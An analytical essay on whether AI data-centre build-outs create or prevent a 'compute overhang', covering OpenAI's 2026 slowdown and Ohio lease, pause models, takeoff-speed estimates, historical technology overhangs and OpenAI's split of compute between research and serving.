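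The test was still OpenAI's own, under its own rules, and the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it found the preliminary evidence. New safeguards may have justified the release, since the framework requires adequate protection, not an indefinite halt. But a joint limit would need a trigger that applied to all developers, and a trigger of this kind only requires one developer to add safeguards to one model.

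OpenAI's most specific trigger for joint action is the approach of recursive self-improvement, which the company is actively working towards. Kahn reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and that by its own measures it had built the "automated research intern" it had promised for September. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it can be done safely. Much could change between a capable research assistant and full autonomy, and OpenAI has not specified a point in between at which developers should slow down. It does favour making developers publish measurements like those Kahn reported, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Governments could at least use the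 published figures to choose a slowdown point before any developer reached it.

### The Ohio lease and the slower training

Critics could also reasonably question how serious OpenAI's slowdown was, given its timing. OpenAI's Ohio lease became public on 17 August 2026. The next day, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" and paused some training.

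The reply is that OpenAI decides separately how much capacity to secure and how fast to train. Developers have to arrange power and buildings years ahead, but can stop a training run immediately. The first 800 MW in Ohio should be available in 2028, so the lease could not have affected any training run in August 2026. The 2023 call was also only about compute for creating new models, and OpenAI needs a great deal of compute for other purposes. Siddiqui reported that in September, while Altman was discussing a pause with his staff, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of capacity. Safety work also takes compute, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored models.

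A developer can sharply slow work on one model while using nearly as much compute as before. OpenAI reported that in the week after the finding about Astra in August, it cut the chips allocated to Astra-class models by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the cut, according to The Next Web. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use in those workloads fell by only about 2%. Some of the chips may have gone to developing other new models, so outsiders should be cautious about announced slowdowns.

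The reply is sound for August 2026, but weaker over a longer period. A long slowdown would threaten the revenue OpenAI needs to pay its rent. If new data centres kept opening during the slowdown, it would also build up the compute overhang that Altman wanted to avoid in 2023, even if the chips served customers until it ended. OpenAI can defend the Ohio lease as compatible with its call for restraint, but that defence is hard to reconcile with the argument in Altman's footnote.

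## Whether more chips make a sudden jump more or less likely

Defenders of the build-out think that using chips early prevents a compute overhang, while critics think the same chips create one. Both can be partly right because they are considering different quantities. Defenders are considering how far developers could quickly enlarge their training runs, and critics are considering how many copies of a new system existing chips could run. New data centres can increase the number of copies without changing how far training runs could quickly grow.

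### Two quantities

Let S be the compute that developers could quickly put into AI, and U the compute they use for frontier training. The first quantity is the ratio between them:

H = S / U

A developer that trains on 100,000 chips but could get a million has an H of 10. It could make its next training effort ten times larger without waiting for more chips to be made.

The second quantity matters once a new system exists. If each copy needs c chips to run, existing chips can support this many copies:

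N = S / c

N also equals H multiplied by U/c, where U/c is the number of copies that the training chips alone could run. A reader of AI Impacts guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight, which would mean the training chips could have run about 1,250 copies. The reader added that this number rises as models grow, because a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only about three times as much to run.

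This is why N can rise while H stays the same. If the chip supply and the compute used for training both grow ninefold, H does not change, because developers are using the new chips in the same proportion as the old ones. If a copy of the new system still needs the same number of chips, N grows ninefold. If developers use the extra compute to train a model three times as large, each copy needs three times as many chips, and N still grows threefold.

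For H, the defenders are therefore right that chips in use add nothing to the overhang. The critics worry about what the first AGI could expand into, which concerns N, and keeping every chip busy does not address this worry.

The value of c depends on how developers use their models as well as on how many chips exist. More efficient software lowers c and so raises N. But a system that works on a problem for hours before answering needs more compute per task, which raises c and lowers N. In the model presented in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, developers could greatly reduce the maximum speed of takeoff by getting more capability out of compute spent when a model is used, for example by building software tools around it. The machines that trained a system can run fewer copies of it if it depends on such methods.

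### What a limit on training does

This example uses illustrative numbers. At the start, a developer can get a million chips and trains on 100,000 of them, and one copy of the first AGI would need 10,000. Over the next two years, the supply of chips triples each year unless someone restrains it.

| Policy over two years | S | U | H | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
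| No limit; training grows with supply | 9 million | 900,000 | 10 | 900 |
| Training frozen | 9 million | 100,000 | 90 | 900 |
| Training may grow 1.5 times a year | 9 million | 225,000 | 40 | 900 |
| Training and supply both held to 1.5 times a year | 2.25 million | 225,000 | 10 | 225 |

Freezing training makes H nine times larger, and letting training grow slowly makes H four times larger. If supply grows by a factor of s each year and training by a factor of u, H grows by a factor of (s/u)^t after t years. H stays constant only if supply and training grow at the same rate. N depends only on supply, so only the last of the four policies slows its growth.

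In February 2023, OpenAI called for a limit on the growth of compute "used for creating new models", which is U. Read literally, this limit matches the fourth row of the table, where H grows fourfold, so it could create the overhang that the same document warned about. OpenAI's later proposals have the same gap, because a cap on capability or on a model's perplexity would restrict U indirectly and leave S free to grow.

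A limit on training could also raise N by delaying AGI. If AGI would have arrived after two years without a limit, there would have been enough chips to run 900 copies. If the limit delayed it by another two years and supply kept tripling each year, there would be enough for 8,100. This example illustrates Altman's argument for short timelines, which depends on supply growing just as fast under a limit. If developers ordered fewer chips during the freeze, so that supply only doubled each year, H and N would each grow fourfold over two years instead of ninefold.

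How the limit ends matters just as much. AI Impacts points out that an overhang does no harm while a limit holds, so the danger comes from a sudden repeal or from developers evading the rules. It advises governments to plan for what follows a limit, such as by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety tests for each large training run. In the illustrative example, if a government allowed training to grow sixfold a year after the two-year freeze while supply kept tripling, developers would need a little over three years to close the ninefold gap. Training would grow quickly over that period rather than jump overnight.

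### What "less of a compute overhang" meant

Altman did not define "compute overhang" in 2023, and researchers had no agreed definition. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that some of its author's friends gave several meanings for "hardware overhang". The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considered this definition useless because very little hardware might be enough with good enough methods. The post proposes a standard meaning, roughly that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up, but advises people to avoid the term or explain it each time.

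Readers of Altman's post ran into this problem almost immediately. One, thinking of H, objected that developers in 2023 could still spend far more on training. Another replied that Altman must have meant a world where people stop working on AGI for ten years while chips keep improving.

The first reader accepted that the argument made sense on this interpretation but found the wording confusing, because "long timelines" can describe two different histories. In one, researchers work steadily and need ten years to build AGI. In the other, they stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. Only the second leaves a large H at the end. OpenAI's argument for moving early is strong against the second history but barely applies to the first, in which developers would have used each generation of chips as it came.

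Steady work could still end in a jump if AGI needs a single insight that nobody has had yet and that existing methods cannot replace, however many chips developers use. The later someone finds it, the more chips there will be to use it on. If OpenAI built everything it plans, a method discovered at the end of 2030 could run in roughly fifty times as many copies as the same method discovered at the end of 2025. The reader who raised this case doubted that it was what Altman meant, because many people in the field expected methods to improve gradually rather than through one decisive discovery.

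If progress depends on a missing insight, Altman's preference for early arrival and the objection to building more data centres are both easy to understand. Nobody can choose when the insight will come, and if it comes late, every data centre built in the meantime will add to the hardware available to use it.

A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* later suggested using two terms. A "pre-AGI" overhang exists if someone could find a route to AGI before training runs reach the largest size developers could manage. A "post-AGI" overhang is the difference between how intelligent the first AGI is and how intelligent it could become with the same compute by improving its own software. The commenter thought short timelines clearly imply a smaller post-AGI overhang, and that Altman might have meant this.

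But a longer search for better methods before AGI should leave fewer improvements for AGI to find, so long timelines could just as well shrink this kind of overhang. The suggestion is more plausible if "long timelines" again means years with little research.

| Meaning of "compute overhang" | Effect of the build-out |
|---|---|
| The largest training runs could quickly grow (H) | None if training grows in step; smaller if training catches up |
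| Existing chips could run many copies of a new system (N) | Larger |
| Enough hardware for human-level AI already exists | More likely, though nobody knows how much is enough |
| The first AGI could get much more out of the same compute | Smaller if more chips help people find better methods first |

One participant in the discussion of Altman's post thought the value of using up an overhang depended on when it happened. In 2010 almost nobody was using much of the available hardware for AI, so the overhang was enormous and there was a lot to gain by reducing it. If researchers had built GPT-3 that year, the participant guessed, AI might have reached its 2023 level by about 2018, and progress would then have been slower because developers would already have been doing big training runs. The participant thought faster progress had stopped being helpful around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI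 released in 2020.

### Takeoff models

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy is the best-known attempt to work out how compute affects the speed of takeoff. Its central measure is "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the software. A developer can double it by using twice as many chips or by finding a method that needs half as many. Davidson estimates how much more effective compute developers need to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that the AI that could do all of them might be many systems working together, and links to an online simulation where readers can change the assumptions.

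Davidson's best guess was that this transition would take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. Scott Alexander compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but still deadly. In Davidson's account, a takeoff can be fast even if developers use every chip as soon as they get it, so avoiding an overhang removes only one cause of sudden progress. His final stage, at a year or less, is as short as Altman's example of a fast takeoff.

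A simple calculation in Davidson's terms illustrates how much an overhang could shorten the passage from 20% to 100%. Assume that training compute and software quality each improve threefold a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold a year, and that the passage normally takes three years. Developers then need 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, times as much effective compute. Suppose a two-year freeze on training ends just as AI reaches the 20% mark, and developers can immediately use the ninefold surplus of chips. The surplus covers the first factor of nine, and the rest takes two more years. With the fourfold surplus from the slower limit, the passage would take a little under two years and five months.

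The overhang in this example shortens a three-year takeoff by up to a year. That is a serious loss if safety research is most productive in the last years before AGI, but it is much less than an overnight jump, and the two-year freeze has also delayed the start of takeoff. In practice, the overhang would probably shorten takeoff by less than a year, because developers need time to install and connect chips, and AI Impacts notes that a very large training run goes better for a team that has recently done one a tenth of the size.

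Researchers also need compute to improve software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. In the model, training compute and better algorithms both extend the time horizon, but progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research budget, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of research compute.

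Under that assumption, limiting training compute growth to 1.5 times a year instead of three times would cut the growth rate of time horizons by a little over 60%. The assumption also implies that a limit covering experiments, as OpenAI's 2023 wording seems to, would slow the discovery of better methods. A limit on only the largest training runs would let researchers keep finding methods they could apply to larger models later. The wider limit would therefore leave a smaller software overhang, although chips would accumulate under either limit.

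#### Pausing while compute grows

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what happens when a developer pauses while its stock of chips keeps growing. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Compute doubles every six months. Research speeds up with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. Improvements in the AI models also make research ten times as productive over the period. Most of these numbers are assumptions or come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, so they are useful mainly for showing how the parts interact.

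At full speed the passage takes 18 months. If the developer pauses for a year at the start, it resumes with four times as much compute. Gan's equations then imply that it needs only about another 11 months, so it makes up nearly seven of the twelve months it lost. The second half of the capability gain takes about two months instead of about three. Defenders of early building warn about this catch-up growth.

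In Gan's model, however, catching up can lower the risk, because some of the risk builds up with every month that a dangerous model is in use, and a faster developer spends fewer months at each level. Even if safety research achieved nothing, the year-long pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the probability, because the developer would be waiting with a more dangerous model.

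The result depends on an assumption that Altman's argument rejects. Gan assumes that making the same capability gain twice as fast is not in itself more dangerous. If rapid change is disproportionately dangerous, for example because people miss warning signs, catching up could cancel or reverse the benefit. Gan identifies this as the overhang worry. But a pause also gives safety researchers time to work. When the paused developer in the model moves its capability-research compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe falls by 21 to 68 percentage points across ten versions of the assumptions.

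Under Gan's equations, a developer can also leave its surplus unused. After a year's delay, it could follow the same path as before with one eighth of its compute instead of half. H measures how large a jump is possible, and whether one happens depends on what developers do and what rules they face. A company under pressure to repay the cost of its data centres might find it hard not to use the surplus.

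The jump could also come from a developer other than the one that paused. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a country that is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If both countries pause for two years while compute keeps doubling every six months, the second country could then secretly resume and catch up in 5.74 months. By the end of the pause, its compute has grown sixteenfold and its own research is four times as fast, but the catch-up time falls by only about half because much of its progress comes from learning the leader's methods.

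#### What more copies would do

Gan's square-root assumption also gives a way to estimate the effect of N. The build-out OpenAI plans would give it about fifty times as much computing power at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2025. If the first AGI could use the same share of it for research in either year, research would go about seven times as fast in the later one. A takeoff that would have taken ten years, Altman's example of a slow one, would take about 17 months. (This ignores any chips added during the takeoff itself.)

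The square root is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If extra copies mostly get in each other's way or have to wait for slow experiments, fifty times the chips might only double the speed. If many copies can work in parallel with little waste, the speedup would be larger. In each case more chips make takeoff faster, and the calculation doesn't assume that any of them were idle beforehand.

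The build-out reduces the risk of a sudden jump compared with a world where developers hold back training while chips accumulate anyway, but increases it compared with a world with fewer chips. Historical evidence can help with the first comparison.

### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology stopped improving for outside reasons while its main input kept improving, and then caught up in a burst. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* draws on a database with 135 entries on costs and production and on 21 case studies of sudden progress. It reports no good example after a review of several hundred graphs.

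The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it improved little until 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet engine for aircraft. Once private buyers could get jet engines, a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and drivers raised it rapidly for two years. Progress then stopped again before the record had quite returned to its earlier trend. Few people had much money at stake in the record, so nobody had hurried to put a jet engine in a car.

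The author also looked at alcohol in the United States, which was illegal from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. There were no usable figures on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In another comparison, supporters of nuclear power think lighter regulation could cut construction costs by a factor of ten, but even they do not expect prices to fall to where the 1960s trend would have put them by now.

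The explanation may be partly political. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and the people who campaigned for it usually resist its repeal. In 1974 American scientists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a conference the next year replaced the ban with strict guidelines. Some of those guidelines have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Investors and researchers also leave a field when a ban makes its future doubtful, and researchers in particular are slow to return.

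Optical cables, in the same data, resemble the case of the missing insight. Their capacity rose steadily, stalled, and then grew quickly until it was back on trend. It stalled because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once, where earlier ones had needed only one. The author set this case aside because no outside event had caused the pause, which was reasonable in a study of bans. But it shows that a technology can catch up rapidly when a difficult set of improvements comes together.

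Readers proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as another example, since they restricted the building of warships while aircraft kept improving. By one reader's count, which gave small carriers less weight, the American carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the war. In the comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the study's author checked the available figures on naval tonnage and found them too unreliable to use. They showed some sign of an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. Another reader objected that the Americans built so many carriers because they were at war. The fleet's growth probably came more from a huge rise in spending than from a backlog of unused technology.

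The study is good evidence that catch-up growth is uncommon and should make people less confident that a pause in AI would end in a sudden jump. AI may still be an exception. A reader at AI Impacts argued that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. The study's author had partly answered this by arguing that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips and so slow their development. Racing cars, by contrast, made up almost none of the market for jet engines.

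We can't learn much about N from any of these cases, because a faster car cannot design the next car and a new kind of cable does not copy itself onto the old ones. History offers some evidence about what happens to technologies after a pause, but hardly any about a technology that could use spare hardware to improve itself.

### Whether chips now stand idle

Evidence from the first half of 2026 fits the claim that developers put chips to work as soon as they arrive well. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that in late March, heavy users of Anthropic's model Claude complained of reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. By May, the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even four-year-old H100 chips, which owners had expected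 to replace after three to five years, were becoming more expensive to rent. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributed the rise to demand strong enough to use every available chip.

This happened even though the world's AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months. Second Thoughts traces the new demand largely to AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours after a single request. A software engineer running several agents can easily use more computing in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

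Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six, so between a fifth and two fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold was not yet running. But these chips were on their way into data centres, and no developer could have started using them overnight.

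A shortage also does not mean that H is small for every developer. OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Other companies used the rest for tasks such as recommending videos, generating images and running smaller language models. A leading developer could take over some of that capacity by offering enough money, without anyone building more.

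Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it rented Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX could not make the site work well for its own model, Grok, because of mismatched chips and delays in connecting it to other sites. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports a rent of $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a little over a million at the end of 2025. The contract therefore gave Anthropic access to additional computing power equal to more than a quarter of what it had at that time.

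The deal supports both sides. Poorly used chips soon went to a better user, as defenders of the build-out expect in a working market. But the deal also shows how quickly a large block of computing power can change hands, which matters if the new user might one day be running an AGI. SpaceX's difficulties show that the chips a company has may be of limited use for training, so counting chips can overstate H.

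The room for this kind of expansion is shrinking. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading developers together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply of new chips. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

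Chip factories are also running out of spare capacity. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and they could switch much of that capacity to AI. Second Thoughts describes this as an overhang that the AI boom has been using up. It cites a forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Many in the industry expect that by 2030 AI will use most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity, and its computing power will be unable to keep growing at the present rate.

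This is the best evidence for the defenders' case. An AGI built around 2030 would find fewer idle factories to convert and less compute held by others than one built in 2023, so its supply of chips could not suddenly grow a hundredfold. But it would start with far more chips. The build-out makes later hardware growth more gradual by moving much of it earlier, before anyone knows how to control the systems that might use it.

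Towards the end of 2026 the shortage began to ease. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply", using "overhang" in yet another sense, to mean unsold stock. Brokers said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. In *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金* (2026), the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to about 35%. It added that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s.

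In the last week of November, rents rose for the H100, the H200 and the Blackwell B200, and fell for the more expensive B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The 50,000 H200s make up about 0.3% of the AI computing power that was operating at the end of 2025, and another company may well rent them. A surplus of that size would hardly change what a developer could do. If several million chips stood unsold while OpenAI and its partners kept opening new sites, H would rise even with no limit on training, and the defenders could no longer say that developers use chips as fast as the industry makes them.

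## How much of the compute goes into creating new models

In February 2023 OpenAI suggested limiting only the growth of compute "used for creating new models", so its total capacity is a poor guide to how far it has moved from that position. Research and training now use a smaller share of OpenAI's compute, but the amount they use still roughly tripled in 2025.

### Research and serving

Epoch AI estimated the split for 2024 from documents OpenAI had given to investors, which journalists later saw. OpenAI put its compute spending that year at $3 billion to train models and $1.8 billion to serve them. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, which it was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which means the research compute OpenAI used in 2024 cost about $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined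 them as research and development (R&D), at $5 billion. On these figures, about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending went into creating new models.

The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and including that spending would raise the serving share. The numbers are still plausible, because OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year and serving costs of $1.8 billion would have left a margin of about half.

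By 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving, according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis of the months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, Epoch AI assumed that 40% of compute went to serving. So the R&D share was probably between 50 and 60%, down from about three quarters. Over the same year OpenAI's revenue more than tripled, so it needed many more chips to serve its customers.

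R&D spending still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The amount of computing grew faster than the spending. Applying each year's split to Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's year-end capacity gives about 280,000 H100 equivalents for R&D in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025, roughly three times as many. (This is a rough calculation, because the split is for a whole year and the capacity is for its last day.)

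OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, but how it will divide the money is less clear. The table includes two illustrative splits.

| Year | Compute spending | R&D | Serving | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | About 74% |
| 2025 | About $17 billion | About $9 billion | About $8 billion | About half |
| 2026, if the split stays even | About $50 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion | Half |
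| 2026, if the R&D share falls to a third | About $50 billion | $17 billion | $33 billion | A third |

Even in the last row, R&D spending nearly doubles. To keep it at the 2025 level, OpenAI would have to cut the R&D share to 18%. Its plans for 2030 imply about fifty times as much computing power as in 2025. If the R&D share halved to a quarter by then, R&D compute would still grow about twenty-five-fold, or 1.9 times a year. Much of the build-out is for customers, but this does not make it compatible with a tight limit on training compute.

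As OpenAI uses more compute to serve its products, it also has more that it could move to R&D. In 2024, switching off every product would have increased its R&D compute by only about a third. In 2025, doing so would have doubled it. H, which compares the compute a developer could quickly use with what it uses for training, rose from about 1.4 to 2 for OpenAI's own chips. Few companies would give up all their revenue for more R&D compute, but one that had just built an AGI might consider giving up part of it.

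The line between the two uses is also less clear than the accounts suggest. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which takes the same kind of computing as answering a customer. Researchers also use finished models to write training data and do research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. This use would count as creating new models under the 2023 wording, but an inspector looking at the chips might not be able to distinguish it from serving customers.

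### What counts as training

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $480 million, or 9.6% of its 2024 R&D compute spending, on final training runs, which produce the models it releases. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

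Most of the $480 million probably went to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a little under $400 million. For most other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted that number into a cost, which requires assumptions about how busy the chips were and what an hour on them cost. The total for final runs could therefore be far off, but final runs would make up most of R&D spending only if the true total were several times higher.

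Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a single video model whose training cost they had to guess, and without that model it falls to about 12%. Both companies are much smaller, with R&D compute budgets of $216 million and $141 million, so the pattern is not limited to OpenAI or to very large budgets.

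These estimates measure spending, and counting computing operations instead would give a somewhat different result. Chips used for experiments often sit idle between jobs or while someone fixes a bug, whereas developers try hard to keep chips busy during a final run. Final runs therefore probably make up more than a tenth of the computing operations in OpenAI's R&D.

A cap on the size of final training runs would have applied directly to about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, while a cap on all the compute used to create new models would have applied to about 74%. OpenAI's 2023 wording fits the wider cap better, since experiments are part of creating a model. The narrower cap would be easier to enforce because a final run is large and lasts for months, while a developer can split experiments into thousands of small jobs.

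### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold from one numbered GPT generation to the next. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not follow this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year.

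| Model | Epoch AI's estimate of the final run |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations |
| GPT-4o | 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
| o1 and other early reasoning models | An extra 1 to 30% on top of the model they started from |
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 |

GPT-4.5 can be compared with the models above it by assuming that its chips ran at 30% of their top speed. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges then gives about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, four to twenty times as many as for GPT-4o.

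Epoch AI explains the drop in terms of the two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, reason and solve problems, partly through reinforcement learning. Developers had typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made post-training far more productive, so a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

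Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. A model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could instead have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because each round of post-training takes longer on a larger model and needs more experiments, and good training tasks were scarce. OpenAI also faced commercial pressure because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming. A smaller model is cheaper to serve as well, though Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered.

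Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks its total development compute was probably higher once experiments are included, because OpenAI's R&D spending grew so much. Even a limit that held OpenAI's final runs to the size of its previous one would not have restricted GPT-5, but a limit on all R&D compute might have, depending on the growth rate it allowed.

The episode also increased the compute overhang in one sense. OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025 while the final training run for its main model got smaller, so it could have enlarged its next run by a greater factor than before. Epoch AI noticed this at the time and warned that growth in training compute could come back "with a vengeance". This suggests that developers do not always enlarge their biggest training runs in step with their chips, which weakens the claim that building early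 prevents an overhang. However, OpenAI was using many of the chips for experiments, through which it learned to get better results from less compute.

Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because the savings came from expanding a part of training that had been very small. In its example, post-training at first costs a tenth as much as pre-training. If a developer increases post-training tenfold, the two stages cost the same, and after another tenfold increase post-training costs $200 million and makes up most of the budget. By one estimate Epoch AI cites, developers could manage a tenfold increase every four months, so the two increases would take eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

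OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The evidence on whether the prediction came true is indirect. In August, Altman said that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. This fits Epoch AI's account that OpenAI had put post-training first, and it gave the company a reason to make its pre-training runs larger again. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, so it evidently meant to keep expanding post-training too. Both statements suggest more training compute, but neither gives the amount for GPT-6.

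### How compute growth affects capability

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks despite its smaller final training run, so the size of that run is not a complete guide to capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker propose a broader relationship between capability and R&D compute. They measure capability using time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a fairly steady rate, and the two trend lines have almost the same slope.

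Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on the compute C used to train a model, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

The product A × C is what Davidson's report calls effective compute. How fast A improves depends on E, the compute used for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If experimental compute grows steadily, A settles into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Putting the equations together gives:

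growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The paper estimates it at about 0.45 and takes a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. If C and E are constant shares of R&D compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of R&D compute. For example, if OpenAI's R&D compute went from tripling every year to tripling every two years, the time horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

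In this equation, a freeze on final runs that let experimental compute keep growing would stop only the growth of C, which with these values would cut the time horizon's growth by about half. Final runs take only about a tenth of R&D spending, so in this model limiting a small part of the compute would have a large effect. Developers could move the freed chips into experiments, but that would increase experimental compute only once, by about a tenth, while C would stay flat for as long as the freeze lasted.

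GPT-5 is a reason to doubt this result. Training compute fell while experimental compute rose, so their shares of R&D compute did not stay constant, yet capability still improved. The equations allow for this if the algorithms improved enough, but they describe algorithms improving smoothly as experiments accumulate, whereas the reasoning methods were a large improvement that came quickly.

The paper tests part of its theory on two families of published models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained the models in its family with the same methods but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, the time horizon should rise by the same percentage each time compute rises by a given percentage. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, explaining 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% after an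 adjustment for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the paper does not treat two families as decisive evidence.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025, in which growth slowed from about 2028. Under their model, AI able to complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 under the earlier trend. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times since, so the exact dates matter less than the size of the delays.

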